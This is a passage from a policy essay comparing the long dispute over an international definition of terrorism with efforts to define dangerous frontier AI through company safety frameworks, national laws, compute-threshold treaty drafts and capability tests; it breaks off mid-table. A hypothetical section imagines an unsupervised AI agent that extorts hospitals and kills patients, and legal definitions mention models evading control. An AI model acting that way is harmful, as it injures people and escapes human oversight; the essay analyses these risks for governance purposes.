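But the test excludes many acts that almost everyone calls terrorism. The gunmen in Mumbai met its conditions only when they took hostages, because no sectoral treaty covers simply shooting people. An attacker who destroyed an empty power station to black out a city would also fall outside it, because the definition requires an intention to harm people or take hostages. A government that had just suffered such an attack would be unlikely to adopt the definition.

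Sources disagree about whether the resolution changed national laws. UNODC's *Defining terrorism*, a teaching module, credits it with an important role in harmonising some of them. Saul finds little influence, and notes in the Global Observatory that 2020 guidance from the Council's own counter-terrorism staff did not press governments to adopt the definition. Both could be right if a few countries used the definition and most did not. The Council offered it three years after ordering states to legislate, which can't have helped, and did not require them to revise their laws.

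### The Lebanon tribunal's ruling

In 2011 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon said that states had already agreed on a definition of terrorism without realizing it. The tribunal, which had Lebanese and international judges, was set up mainly to try those responsible for the 2005 bombing that killed the former prime minister Rafic Hariri. It applied Lebanese law, which defined terrorism partly by the means used, such as explosives and poisons. Its appeal judges decided to interpret that law in light of international law, so they first had to establish what the international law on terrorism was.

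The Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Interlocutory Decision on the Applicable Law* (2011) found a definition of terrorism in customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow a practice and believe the law requires it. The judges held that terrorism in peacetime was a customary crime with three elements: a criminal act or the threat of one, the intent to spread fear or coerce an authority, and a transnational element. They cited UN resolutions, treaties and court decisions, as well as 37 national laws that they considered broadly in agreement.

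If the tribunal was right, much of the trouble with resolution 1373 was already over. Saul examined the 37 laws and found that many described different things. Iraq's concerned civil war and sectarian strife, Egypt's public disorder, and Peru's subversion of the constitution. Uzbekistan's extended to harm to international relations, and Saudi Arabia's included violations of honour. Some were not criminal definitions. The tribunal had also chosen what it considered the best examples and left out about 160 other states.

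Another weakness in the judges' case is that many terrorism laws exist because the Security Council ordered states to write them. Their number mainly shows that states obeyed the Council, and is poor evidence that they independently reached a shared view. The differences between the laws are more informative, because the Council left the content to each government.

The criminal law scholar Ambos thinks that terrorism "comes close" to being a true international crime but has not become one, and that the tribunal should have applied Lebanese law as Lebanese courts understood it. The ruling did identify a common core, and Ambos agrees that the general elements can be inferred from international sources. But the ruling's definition covers only peacetime, so it avoids most of the dispute over armed conflict. According to Saul, later national courts have not accepted that an agreed international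 definition exists.

### Financial standards as a working definition

In *The Lexicon of Terror*, Zarate and Watson argue that governments have adopted a common definition of terrorism through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 countries created the FATF in 1989, and more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its rules. Zarate worked on terrorist financing as a senior US Treasury official.

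FATF's definition of a terrorist act repeats the two-part test in the Financing Convention and has no exemption for liberation movements. FATF also defines "terrorist" and "terrorist organisation", terms the convention leaves undefined.

Governments follow these standards because failing to do so can be expensive. Assessors from other members examine a jurisdiction's laws and publish ratings. A jurisdiction that does badly may go on a "grey list" for extra monitoring or, in rare cases, a "black list" that can lead other members to restrict its banks. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP, though some earlier studies found little or no effect. Pakistan's foreign minister said staying on the grey list could cost the country $10 billion a year.

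By February 2022, 100 of the 120 jurisdictions assessed met the standard on criminalising terrorist financing, according to Zarate and Watson. Some countries met it after resisting the same idea at the UN. Malaysia had formally submitted the OIC's proposal to exempt liberation struggles from the draft convention, but its own law contained no such exemption and received a perfect score in 2015. Pakistan had attached a similar exemption when it joined the bombings treaty in 2002, but its financing law satisfied the assessors by 2019.

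Iran agreed in 2016 to remove an exemption for groups fighting "foreign occupation, colonialism and racism", but its parliament passed a bill in 2018 that kept a version of it. The bill then lapsed, and FATF reimposed its full countermeasures in 2020. Zarate and Watson see FATF's decision as support for their argument, because FATF works by consensus and no member blocked it.

The standard probably does not amount to an agreed definition of terrorism. Like the Financing Convention, it concerns only paying for terrorism, so a government can satisfy it and still have a separate terrorism offence that covers peaceful dissent.

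The ratings also measure only part of the problem. Five jurisdictions still fell short after follow-up reviews, and Zarate and Watson's account shows that each one's law covered too little. Slovenia's, for example, did not cover every purpose for which someone might fund a terrorist organisation. Zarate and Watson don't mention any jurisdiction that failed because its definition was too broad. FATF therefore seems to have set a minimum that most laws meet, but no limit on how broad they can be. They admit that repressive governments could use the definition against dissent, but reply that this is true of any definition.

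In the March 2026 debate, Côte d'Ivoire defended its terrorism law against questions raised by Saul, now the UN's special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights. According to Fuhrer, its representative said that FATF experts had helped to draft the law and had confirmed that it complied with international law. Governments can evidently cite a good rating in response to human rights criticism, whether or not the assessors checked for the faults the critics raise.

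Saul had proposed a model definition that January. It would cover only deliberate killing, serious injury and hostage-taking, and require a political or ideological purpose. It would exclude most property damage, humanitarian work, protests that do not cause death or serious injury, and conduct in armed conflict that complies with humanitarian law. The OIC also wanted a precise definition but said it must exclude the legitimate struggle of people under occupation. The OIC's members had been passing financial assessments for years, and its position on the general definition had not changed.

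### What AI companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, took on a duty of this kind by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model it couldn't keep below those thresholds. The commitments left each company to decide what was severe and what was intolerable, with advice from its home government "as appropriate".

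The day after the companies made their promises, 27 countries and the EU said they would work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without any shared thresholds.

The comparison with resolution 1373 is an extrapolation, and the Seoul promises were voluntary. But in both cases, all parties accept the same duty and each decides when it applies.

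In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies had at the time against 65 weighted criteria. They drew the criteria from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recorded the passages that supported each score.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 percent, so impossible demands don't fully explain the low scores.

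The weaknesses closely resemble those of an undefined crime. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without a measurable condition. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, and it was unclear who would make the final decision. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so one company's lower standards could justify another's. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

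Most of the twelve scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. Their plans for preventing loss of control often consisted of research still to be done. Outside checks were rare, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

These scores rate written frameworks, and a company may be more or less careful than its framework suggests. The judgements are partly subjective, and the benchmark comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this paper. Stelling and colleagues accept that low marks may be natural for such a young field. The gap between the median and what other companies had already managed is more informative than the absolute scores.

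### Definitions in law

Legislators have begun to make these frameworks enforceable, and some have supplied their own definitions. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties on developers of frontier models. China has no general AI statute that defines catastrophic risk. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, is non-binding guidance. Its 2023 measures on generative AI are binding, but they mainly govern services offered to the public and the content those services produce.

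| Text | What it covers | Deaths or money | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: "systemic risk" | Risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affect the EU market through the models' reach, or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, and that can spread at scale | No figure | Duties apply since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 |
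| California SB 53: "catastrophic risk" | A single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended: "catastrophic risk" | Largely the same as California | Same as California | Start date of 1 January 2027 |
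| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | A broad range of risks, including misuse of weapons knowledge, cyberattacks and loss of control that threatens human survival | No figure | Guidance only |
| China's generative AI measures | Prohibited content, including incitement to subvert the state and harm to the national image | No figure | In force since August 2023 |

Unlike California's wording, the EU's could cover a model that discriminated against millions of people without injuring any of them. California also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The word "lawful" makes this exclusion closer to the OIC's version of the exclusion clause than to the Coordinator's, since an agency would lose the exclusion by breaking the law.

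New York's legislature first set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, then adopted California's figure when it amended the act. Definitions can evidently converge without a treaty when one legislature copies another. But both states are in the same country and regulate many of the same companies, which had good reason to prefer a single rule.

Companies still set their own thresholds even where the law supplies definitions. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. If a framework says only that "we may consider pausing", a violation is hard to prove, so the law may give companies a reason to write vaguely. The EU's approach leaves less to the company's discretion. A developer can show compliance by signing a code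 of practice, and must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

### One incident under each definition

Suppose a criminal gang tells an AI agent to extort money from hospitals and then lets it run unsupervised. The agent, which runs on a frontier model, breaks into hospital networks in several countries overnight and locks their records. Thirty patients die, another 15 are seriously injured, and the attack causes $600 million in property damage. Assume that each law applies to the model's developer.

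In the EU this counts as a "serious incident", because one death is enough to qualify. The developer must report it to the AI Office, along with possible corrective measures. The harm to health and public security also fits the description of systemic risk.

The agent's conduct fits California's definition because it carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the attack does not count as a catastrophe there, because 45 casualties and $600 million are both below the state's thresholds. Any death caused by loss of control over a model would have to be reported, but this agent did what its user asked. New York's amended act would give essentially the same answer once it takes effect. Serious injuries to six more patients would have put the attack over the threshold in both states without changing its status in the EU.

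The Chinese framework lists AI-assisted cyberattacks as a risk but does not state when one becomes catastrophic. By contrast, China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, put an incident in the most serious class if direct losses exceed 100 million yuan (about $14 million). If an AI-assisted attack cost a Chinese hospital network that much, these rules would require the network's operator, not the model's developer, to report it.

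The figures matter more for reporting an attack than for preventing one. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers what a model could foreseeably do, and a model that can harm 45 patients can probably harm 51. A careful developer should have planned for this attack under any of the definitions. After the attack, though, different regulators would have different information. In September 2026, the United States and China discussed a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents. If they set it up and each used its own definitions, one government could expect a warning that the other saw no reason to send.

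### Acting before agreeing

The strongest argument for imposing duties without a shared definition is that waiting for one may mean having no duties at all. Twenty-five years after resolution 1373, the draft convention is still unfinished, while national terrorism laws are common and states cooperate under them. Even Saul, one of the resolution's sharpest critics, accepts in the Global Observatory that much of the resulting law and cooperation has been valuable and principled. If a government waited for a common definition of dangerous capability, several generations of AI models could be released before it imposed any duties.

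Mismatched definitions may also do less harm in AI than in terrorism. A terrorist suspect looks for the country with the most lenient law, but a company that wants to sell a model in Europe has to meet European rules and may find it cheaper to apply them everywhere. A developer with no European customers, or a government running its own system, would not have that incentive. Nor would the incentive help after someone published a model's weights, since users could run their own copies in any country without a rule.

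The more serious risk is that governments would abuse an undefined duty. A UN resolution could require every state to prevent AI from endangering public security without defining the term. China already prohibits generative AI services from producing content that harms the national image, and a government with similar rules could present them as compliance with its international duty. Governments did the same when they prosecuted dissidents under terrorism laws that the Security Council had told them to write. Duties that apply only to developers of frontier models would expose far fewer people to prosecution than terrorism laws do. But those developers decide what hundreds of millions of people can ask a model, so censorship of one product could affect a large number of users.

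Resolution 1566 suggests that narrowing a duty later is difficult, because by then each government has a law that it likes. A council or summit wanting to act quickly on AI could avoid some of this difficulty by including a narrow definition from the start, even an incomplete one. The definition might cover only unsupervised cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons, and state that no government may cite the duty to justify restrictions on anything else. States could still regulate more under their own authority, but without the kind of international endorsement that resolution 1373 gave them.

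FATF's record suggests that such a minimum could spread if outsiders checked national laws and governments that fell short faced penalties. The assessors would have to mark down definitions that were too broad as well as those that were too narrow. The penalty might be losing access to advanced chips or cloud computing, which a few countries and companies control. That threat could move a government that depends on foreign suppliers, much as the fear of losing foreign capital moved Pakistan. It would work less well on the United States, which is home to many of those suppliers, or on China, which is building its own.

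## Defining danger by outcome, purpose or computing power

Even a narrow definition of dangerous AI has to give inspectors and courts something to check. It could be based on the harm drafters fear, the purpose for which people build or use a system, or a quantity such as the computing power used to train it. States have tried all three in earlier treaties, mostly on weapons rather than terrorism.

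### Bans defined by their worst outcome

Some campaigners want governments to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. They sometimes describe the target as any AI that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, the lawyer Katalina Hernández (2025) objects that such a rule can't operate in time, because a breach would be proved only by extinction, when nobody would be left to enforce the rule.

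Hernández wants the law to apply to dangerous conditions before they cause harm, and points out that it often does. European regulators can fine a company for inadequate data security even if nobody has broken in. American export-control law makes it an offence to supply restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended. Hernández's illustrations for AI are precursors such as the ability to self-replicate, acquire resources or systematically deceive people. These are capabilities, so someone would have to test for them.

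In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, the blogger tsvibt (2024) had earlier asked how governments might ban research aimed at machines more capable than humanity, and wondered whether a vague definition would be a problem. Courts already rule on things nobody can observe directly, such as, in tsvibt's example of a murder trial, whether the killer meant to kill and whether they reasonably believed their own life was in danger. A ban might also discourage research even if people could evade it, since researchers generally want to publish and to win social approval for their work.

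Hernández replies that society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder trial. Murderers also go to prison, whereas an AGI ban would probably resemble the EU AI Act. The Act prohibits selling or using certain systems, such as those for social scoring, but not developing them. It relies mainly on fines, which large companies could treat as a cost of doing business. Hernández compares these companies to multinationals that stay just within the tax laws and get away with perhaps 80 percent of what those laws were supposed to prevent.

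A reader who works in Tokyo offered a counterexample in a comment on *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*. The reader said that Japan's tax authority keeps its rules ambiguous and decides for itself when a company has violated the spirit of the law. It publishes answers to companies' questions, but doesn't consider itself bound by them if a company exploits a loophole in bad faith. Apparently, a vague rule can restrain clever lawyers if companies respect the authority that applies it. But few governments would give foreign inspectors that much discretion over their leading companies, so Hernández's argument for precision seems stronger for a treaty than for national law.

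Precise rules can also cover the wrong things. Another reader mentioned the US assault weapons ban of 1994 to 2004, which listed models and features in detail. Many of those features were largely cosmetic, and powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. A third reader objected that most proposals for an AGI ban already use limits on computing power or chips. Hernández conceded that the original claim was "probably too broad" and said it was mainly about the language campaigners use.

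### Purpose and the general-purpose criterion

A court would usually apply the draft terrorism convention's purpose test after an attack, when it can examine what the attacker did and said. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies a purpose test to materials that nobody has used yet.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Under this general-purpose criterion, these chemicals are banned unless the holder has a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit it. Permitted purposes are peaceful work such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't depend on poisoning people; and law enforcement.

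The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* uses chlorine to explain the criterion. Industry produces more than 55 million tonnes of chlorine a year, and it is legal at a waterworks, but the same gas becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to kill people. The criterion also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, which a list can't do.

Chemical weapons inspectors can often infer purpose from the quantity they find. A laboratory might keep a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but it wouldn't need a tonne. Quantity is a weaker clue under the Biological Weapons Convention, because a few bacteria can grow into a large stock within days.

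A general-purpose AI model gives even fewer clues to its purpose. An attacker designing a pathogen and a student doing homework can use identical copies, and each needs only one. The developer can truthfully say that it built the model for ordinary commercial work. If states copied the chemical rule and banned all powerful models except those with a peaceful purpose, almost every company would qualify for the exception. A harmful purpose appears only when a user makes a request, and the request does not always reveal it.

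Inspectors could still find some evidence of purpose, for example that a developer had trained a model further on data about dangerous viruses, removed its safeguards or sold it to a weapons laboratory. A purpose test would therefore suit specialised tools better than frontier models, though this is an extrapolation from the chemical rules. A purpose test for AGI would have its own loophole. As tsvibt notes, a company could say that it was building a system good at scientific thinking but bad at acting by itself.

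### Kilograms, kilometres and kilotons

Hernández prefers numerical thresholds and offers nuclear treaties as a model, citing 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, and nuclear tests with "zero yield". But these figures serve quite different purposes, and most are not treaty bans.

The International Atomic Energy Agency calls 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, a "significant quantity". Someone might be able to make a first bomb from roughly this much. A state may legally own far more, as Japan does with its over 40 tonnes of plutonium. Inspectors use the figure to determine how large a loss they must be able to detect. Some experts think it is too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

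The missile figures come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among 35 countries to coordinate their exports. Members have agreed to refuse most exports of missiles above that limit, but the arrangement doesn't stop anyone from building one. It may also encourage engineers to design missiles that fall just below the limit. The BrahMos cruise missile, which India developed with Russia, had an official range of 290 km until India joined the regime in 2016. The next year India tested a version with a range of about 450 km.

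The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is closer to what Hernández has in mind. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground tests of nuclear weapons with yields above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side had to estimate the other's yields from seismic waves and could be wrong by a factor of two. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. Many seismologists replied that the rock under the main Soviet test site transmitted waves better than the rock in Nevada, so Soviet explosions looked larger than they were. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's site, and the treaty entered into force in 1990 with new measurement rules.

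"Zero yield" is not an exact standard. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has still not entered into force, bans any nuclear explosion but doesn't define one, and the term "zero yield" doesn't appear in it. The United States takes the treaty to forbid any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Such an experiment can release too little energy for distant sensors to detect. In 2020 the US State Department said that Russian experiments had produced nuclear yield, which Russia denied.

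States can disagree about compliance even when a treaty sets a numerical limit. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile, the 9M729, well beyond 500 km, while Russia said it could fly no further than 480 km. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch container to foreign military officials. American officials did not attend because seeing the container would not prove the missile's range, and the United States left the treaty that August.

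These disputes were about measurement, not about whether a weapon served a just cause. The one over the 150-kiloton limit became manageable once both governments let outsiders measure. No measurement could settle the argument over the draft terrorism convention's exclusion clause. A numerical limit on AI might therefore avoid one cause of the terrorism deadlock, provided governments accept inspections.

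### Compute thresholds in the EU and in a draft treaty

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP creates only a legal presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The threshold therefore determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case, and the Commission can still consider what the model does.

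The draft treaty on superintelligence gives its numbers much more work. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. It defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This is an outcome definition with the word "could" added, and no tester could safely check it. The obligations depend instead on training compute:

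- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is banned.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must show its code and data to the treaty's technical body, use only approved techniques and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²² FLOP, training needs no approval.
- A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models.

The draft connects its definition to the numerical limits by requiring the parties to assume that a developer who exceeds them without authorisation aims to create superintelligence. The treaty text on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, contains the same presumption. Some drug laws work similarly, such as Singapore's, which presumes that anyone with more than two grams of pure heroin is a trafficker unless they can prove otherwise. But the draft treaty's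 definitions don't give the developer that chance. A hospital that trained a very large diagnostic model without permission would legally count as trying to build superintelligence, although the technical body could authorise exceptions for medicine and other uses it considered safe.

The limits are deliberately low. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the upper limit, and between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded that limit by mid-2025. The researchers would rather restrict capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so they chose compute, which is relatively easy to define and measure. The draft still needs a rule for counting operations, because chips can calculate at different levels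 of numerical precision.

### How a fixed limit weakens

The draft treaty cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold each year as developers find better methods. If that trend continues, a fixed limit will allow more capable models each year. By *t* years after signing, the parties would have to lower a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ to keep the permitted capability constant.

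| Years after signature | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is worth at the original efficiency | Limit needed to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ |

The gain reaches a hundredfold after a little over four years. A run just below 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, could then produce a model as capable as one trained at the upper limit when the treaty began. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips could finish that run in about a week. They cost around $500,000 in 2025 and are the largest group of chips that the draft lets anyone own outside a monitored facility.

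The EU's threshold has the same problem. Legislators settled on 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. Three years at the same rate is a 27-fold gain, so matching a model that was at the threshold then would now take only about 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Progress can also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute to about a seventh, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. Some newer models improve by doing more calculation when they answer a question, and a limit on training compute doesn't cover that calculation.

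The draft would therefore restrict research into more efficient training as well. The researchers accept that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but don't think a limit on compute can last without it. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and propose monitoring them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. These checks would bring back some of the difficulty of judging purpose, because inspectors would have to decide whether a mathematician's work was likely to make training more efficient.

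### Checking a compute limit

Before a model exists, inspectors can look for the chips and electricity that a large training run needs. Under the draft treaty, governments would have 120 days to move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into declared facilities and register them. They would then update the register at least every 90 days.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Monitors would learn more than whether a run stayed below the threshold. Routine reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and interruptions could show how reliable a country's computing network is. Better AI analysis would help monitors catch cheating, but also extract secrets, including from data stored years earlier.

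Daley thinks these problems could reinforce each other. A government that fears spying gives monitors less data, which makes them less certain. Politicians who oppose the agreement can use this uncertainty to demand more access, which then makes the spying problem worse.

Negotiations over a nuclear test ban ran into a similar problem. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, not technical findings. The two sides also had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

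A compute threshold would raise similar questions, such as how large a secret run the monitors must be able to detect, and whether several smaller runs in different countries count as one. Daley suggests designing the monitoring so that the inspected country can check what the monitors collect and keep, but admits it's unclear whether this would work against a hostile government.

*Trust but Quantify*, an Uppsala University study by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, using weights the researchers chose themselves. The START I treaty on American and Soviet nuclear weapons came first with about 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored about 19. Political conditions explained the outliers better than the danger of the weapons did. For AI, Wan and colleagues consider reporting duties more feasible than deep access to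 systems and training data. Reporting duties would be enough for Daley's warning system, but probably not for the draft treaty's ban, which relies on inspectors reading the training code.

### Moving the line after signature

PauseAI, a campaign group, wants to ban training any AI model with more than 10¹² parameters, more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or an expected score above 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The test limit was roughly GPT-4's score in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024 with weights anyone could download, scored 88.5 percent with 671 billion parameters, which put it over the test limit but well under the other two. A PauseAI advocate who explained the limits to Hernández accepted that they might be too strict or too permissive, but preferred to err on the side of caution.

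A treaty needs some way to revise such a line, and ordinary amendments are slow. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single state can block an amendment by voting against it, and an amendment takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it.

The convention has a faster procedure for technical and administrative changes to its annexes, including the schedules, which list chemicals and determine what states must declare. The head of the OPCW evaluates a proposal within 60 days, and the OPCW's Executive Council makes a recommendation within another 90. If the council supports the change and no state objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a state objects, the full conference of parties decides at its next session. States don't have to ratify the change, and it normally takes effect 180 days after approval.

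States first used this procedure to add chemicals after the attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The poison was a novichok, one of a family of nerve agents the Soviet Union had developed. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) reports that the schedules had not changed since 1997, despite published claims about these agents.

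Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed the addition. Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia objected at first, but changed its position after other states accepted its proposal to list further chemicals. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, and they took effect on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). The annex doesn't use the word "novichok", which may have made the change easier for Russia to accept.

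The whole process took 27 months from the attack. A compute limit would become about twelve times weaker in that time if training costs kept falling threefold a year. But the delay mattered less for chemicals, because the general-purpose criterion already made the poison a chemical weapon. The list only affected what states had to declare and what inspectors could check. Kelle warns about the limits of such lists and suggests that states reaffirm the criterion. An AI treaty could also combine a broad ban with an easily updated list, but the ban would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose model.

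The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has a stronger mechanism. Parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, if that majority includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. These "adjustments" bind every party without ratification. The protocol originally required states to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying gases. Parties agreed in 1990 to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries to 1996. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which states must ratify. If an AI treaty followed this model, states could lower a compute limit quickly, but they would have to ratify an amendment to cover the compute a model uses when answering questions.

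The European Commission can change the EU's 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. This is quick because the member states have already given EU institutions the power to make law. One treaty proposal that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would have states meet at least once a year to revise its threshold. Other researchers have argued for revisions as often as every couple of months.

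The draft treaty on superintelligence would let the head of its technical body lower a limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, approved it. Either country could therefore restore the old limit by withholding approval, and that limit would grow weaker every year. Drafters could instead write in a yearly reduction that would continue unless both countries agreed to stop it. This idea is extrapolated from the arithmetic above and is not in the draft.

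### Conditions for relaxing a limit

Governments may also hesitate to accept a limit if they can't see how it would end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks what should allow the parties to raise a compute limit. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, but that some other states that could eventually develop frontier AI have not.

Finke judges each possible condition on accuracy (whether it shows that the risk has fallen), verifiability (whether states can tell when someone has met it), sovereignty (how much freedom it leaves states), and precedent (whether earlier treaties have used it successfully). Accuracy matters most in Finke's scenario, followed by sovereignty.

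| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the limit | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
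| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the conditions for later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are one researcher's judgement, but they show why the problem is difficult. Progress in preparedness is the most accurate condition, yet experts don't agree on how to measure it. An absence of incidents is easier to verify, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. A period without incidents would also be little evidence that the more powerful models developers built after the limit rose would be safe.

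Earlier treaties offer little guidance. None of the treaties Finke surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Several instead let individual states leave if "extraordinary events" threaten their supreme interests. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles.

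Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties couldn't agree on conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre took. Finke's proposal would leave the hardest definition until later, as negotiators of the draft terrorism convention have done, but it would set a deadline and have a limit in force in the meantime.

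Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under the limit. If training costs kept falling threefold a year, a limit fixed for the full five years would have lost most of its effect by the time the parties voted on whether to relax it.

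## Whether capability tests can draw the line

A compute limit applies to a model based on how much computation was used to train it, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A capability threshold would apply once tests showed that a model had reached a stated level of dangerous capability. The threshold wouldn't weaken as training became cheaper, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is just as dangerous if it cost less to train. But someone has to run the tests and decide what the results mean.

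Anthropic published its first capability thresholds in September 2023. It hoped that if one of its models reached a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act too. Anthropic (2026) reported that this had mostly not happened, partly because the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic added stricter safeguards as a precaution, but admitted that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking others to do the same.

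### The parts of a threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

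A threshold like CB-2 has six parts, and each one requires judgement.

| Part | In CB-2 | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | A group without top scientists uses a model to develop a novel weapon | Whether expertise is what such groups lack |
| Capability | Functionally replacing those scientists | Which parts of an expert's work matter |
| Test | Teams use the model on stand-in research problems, and graders score their reports | How far the results carry over to weapons |
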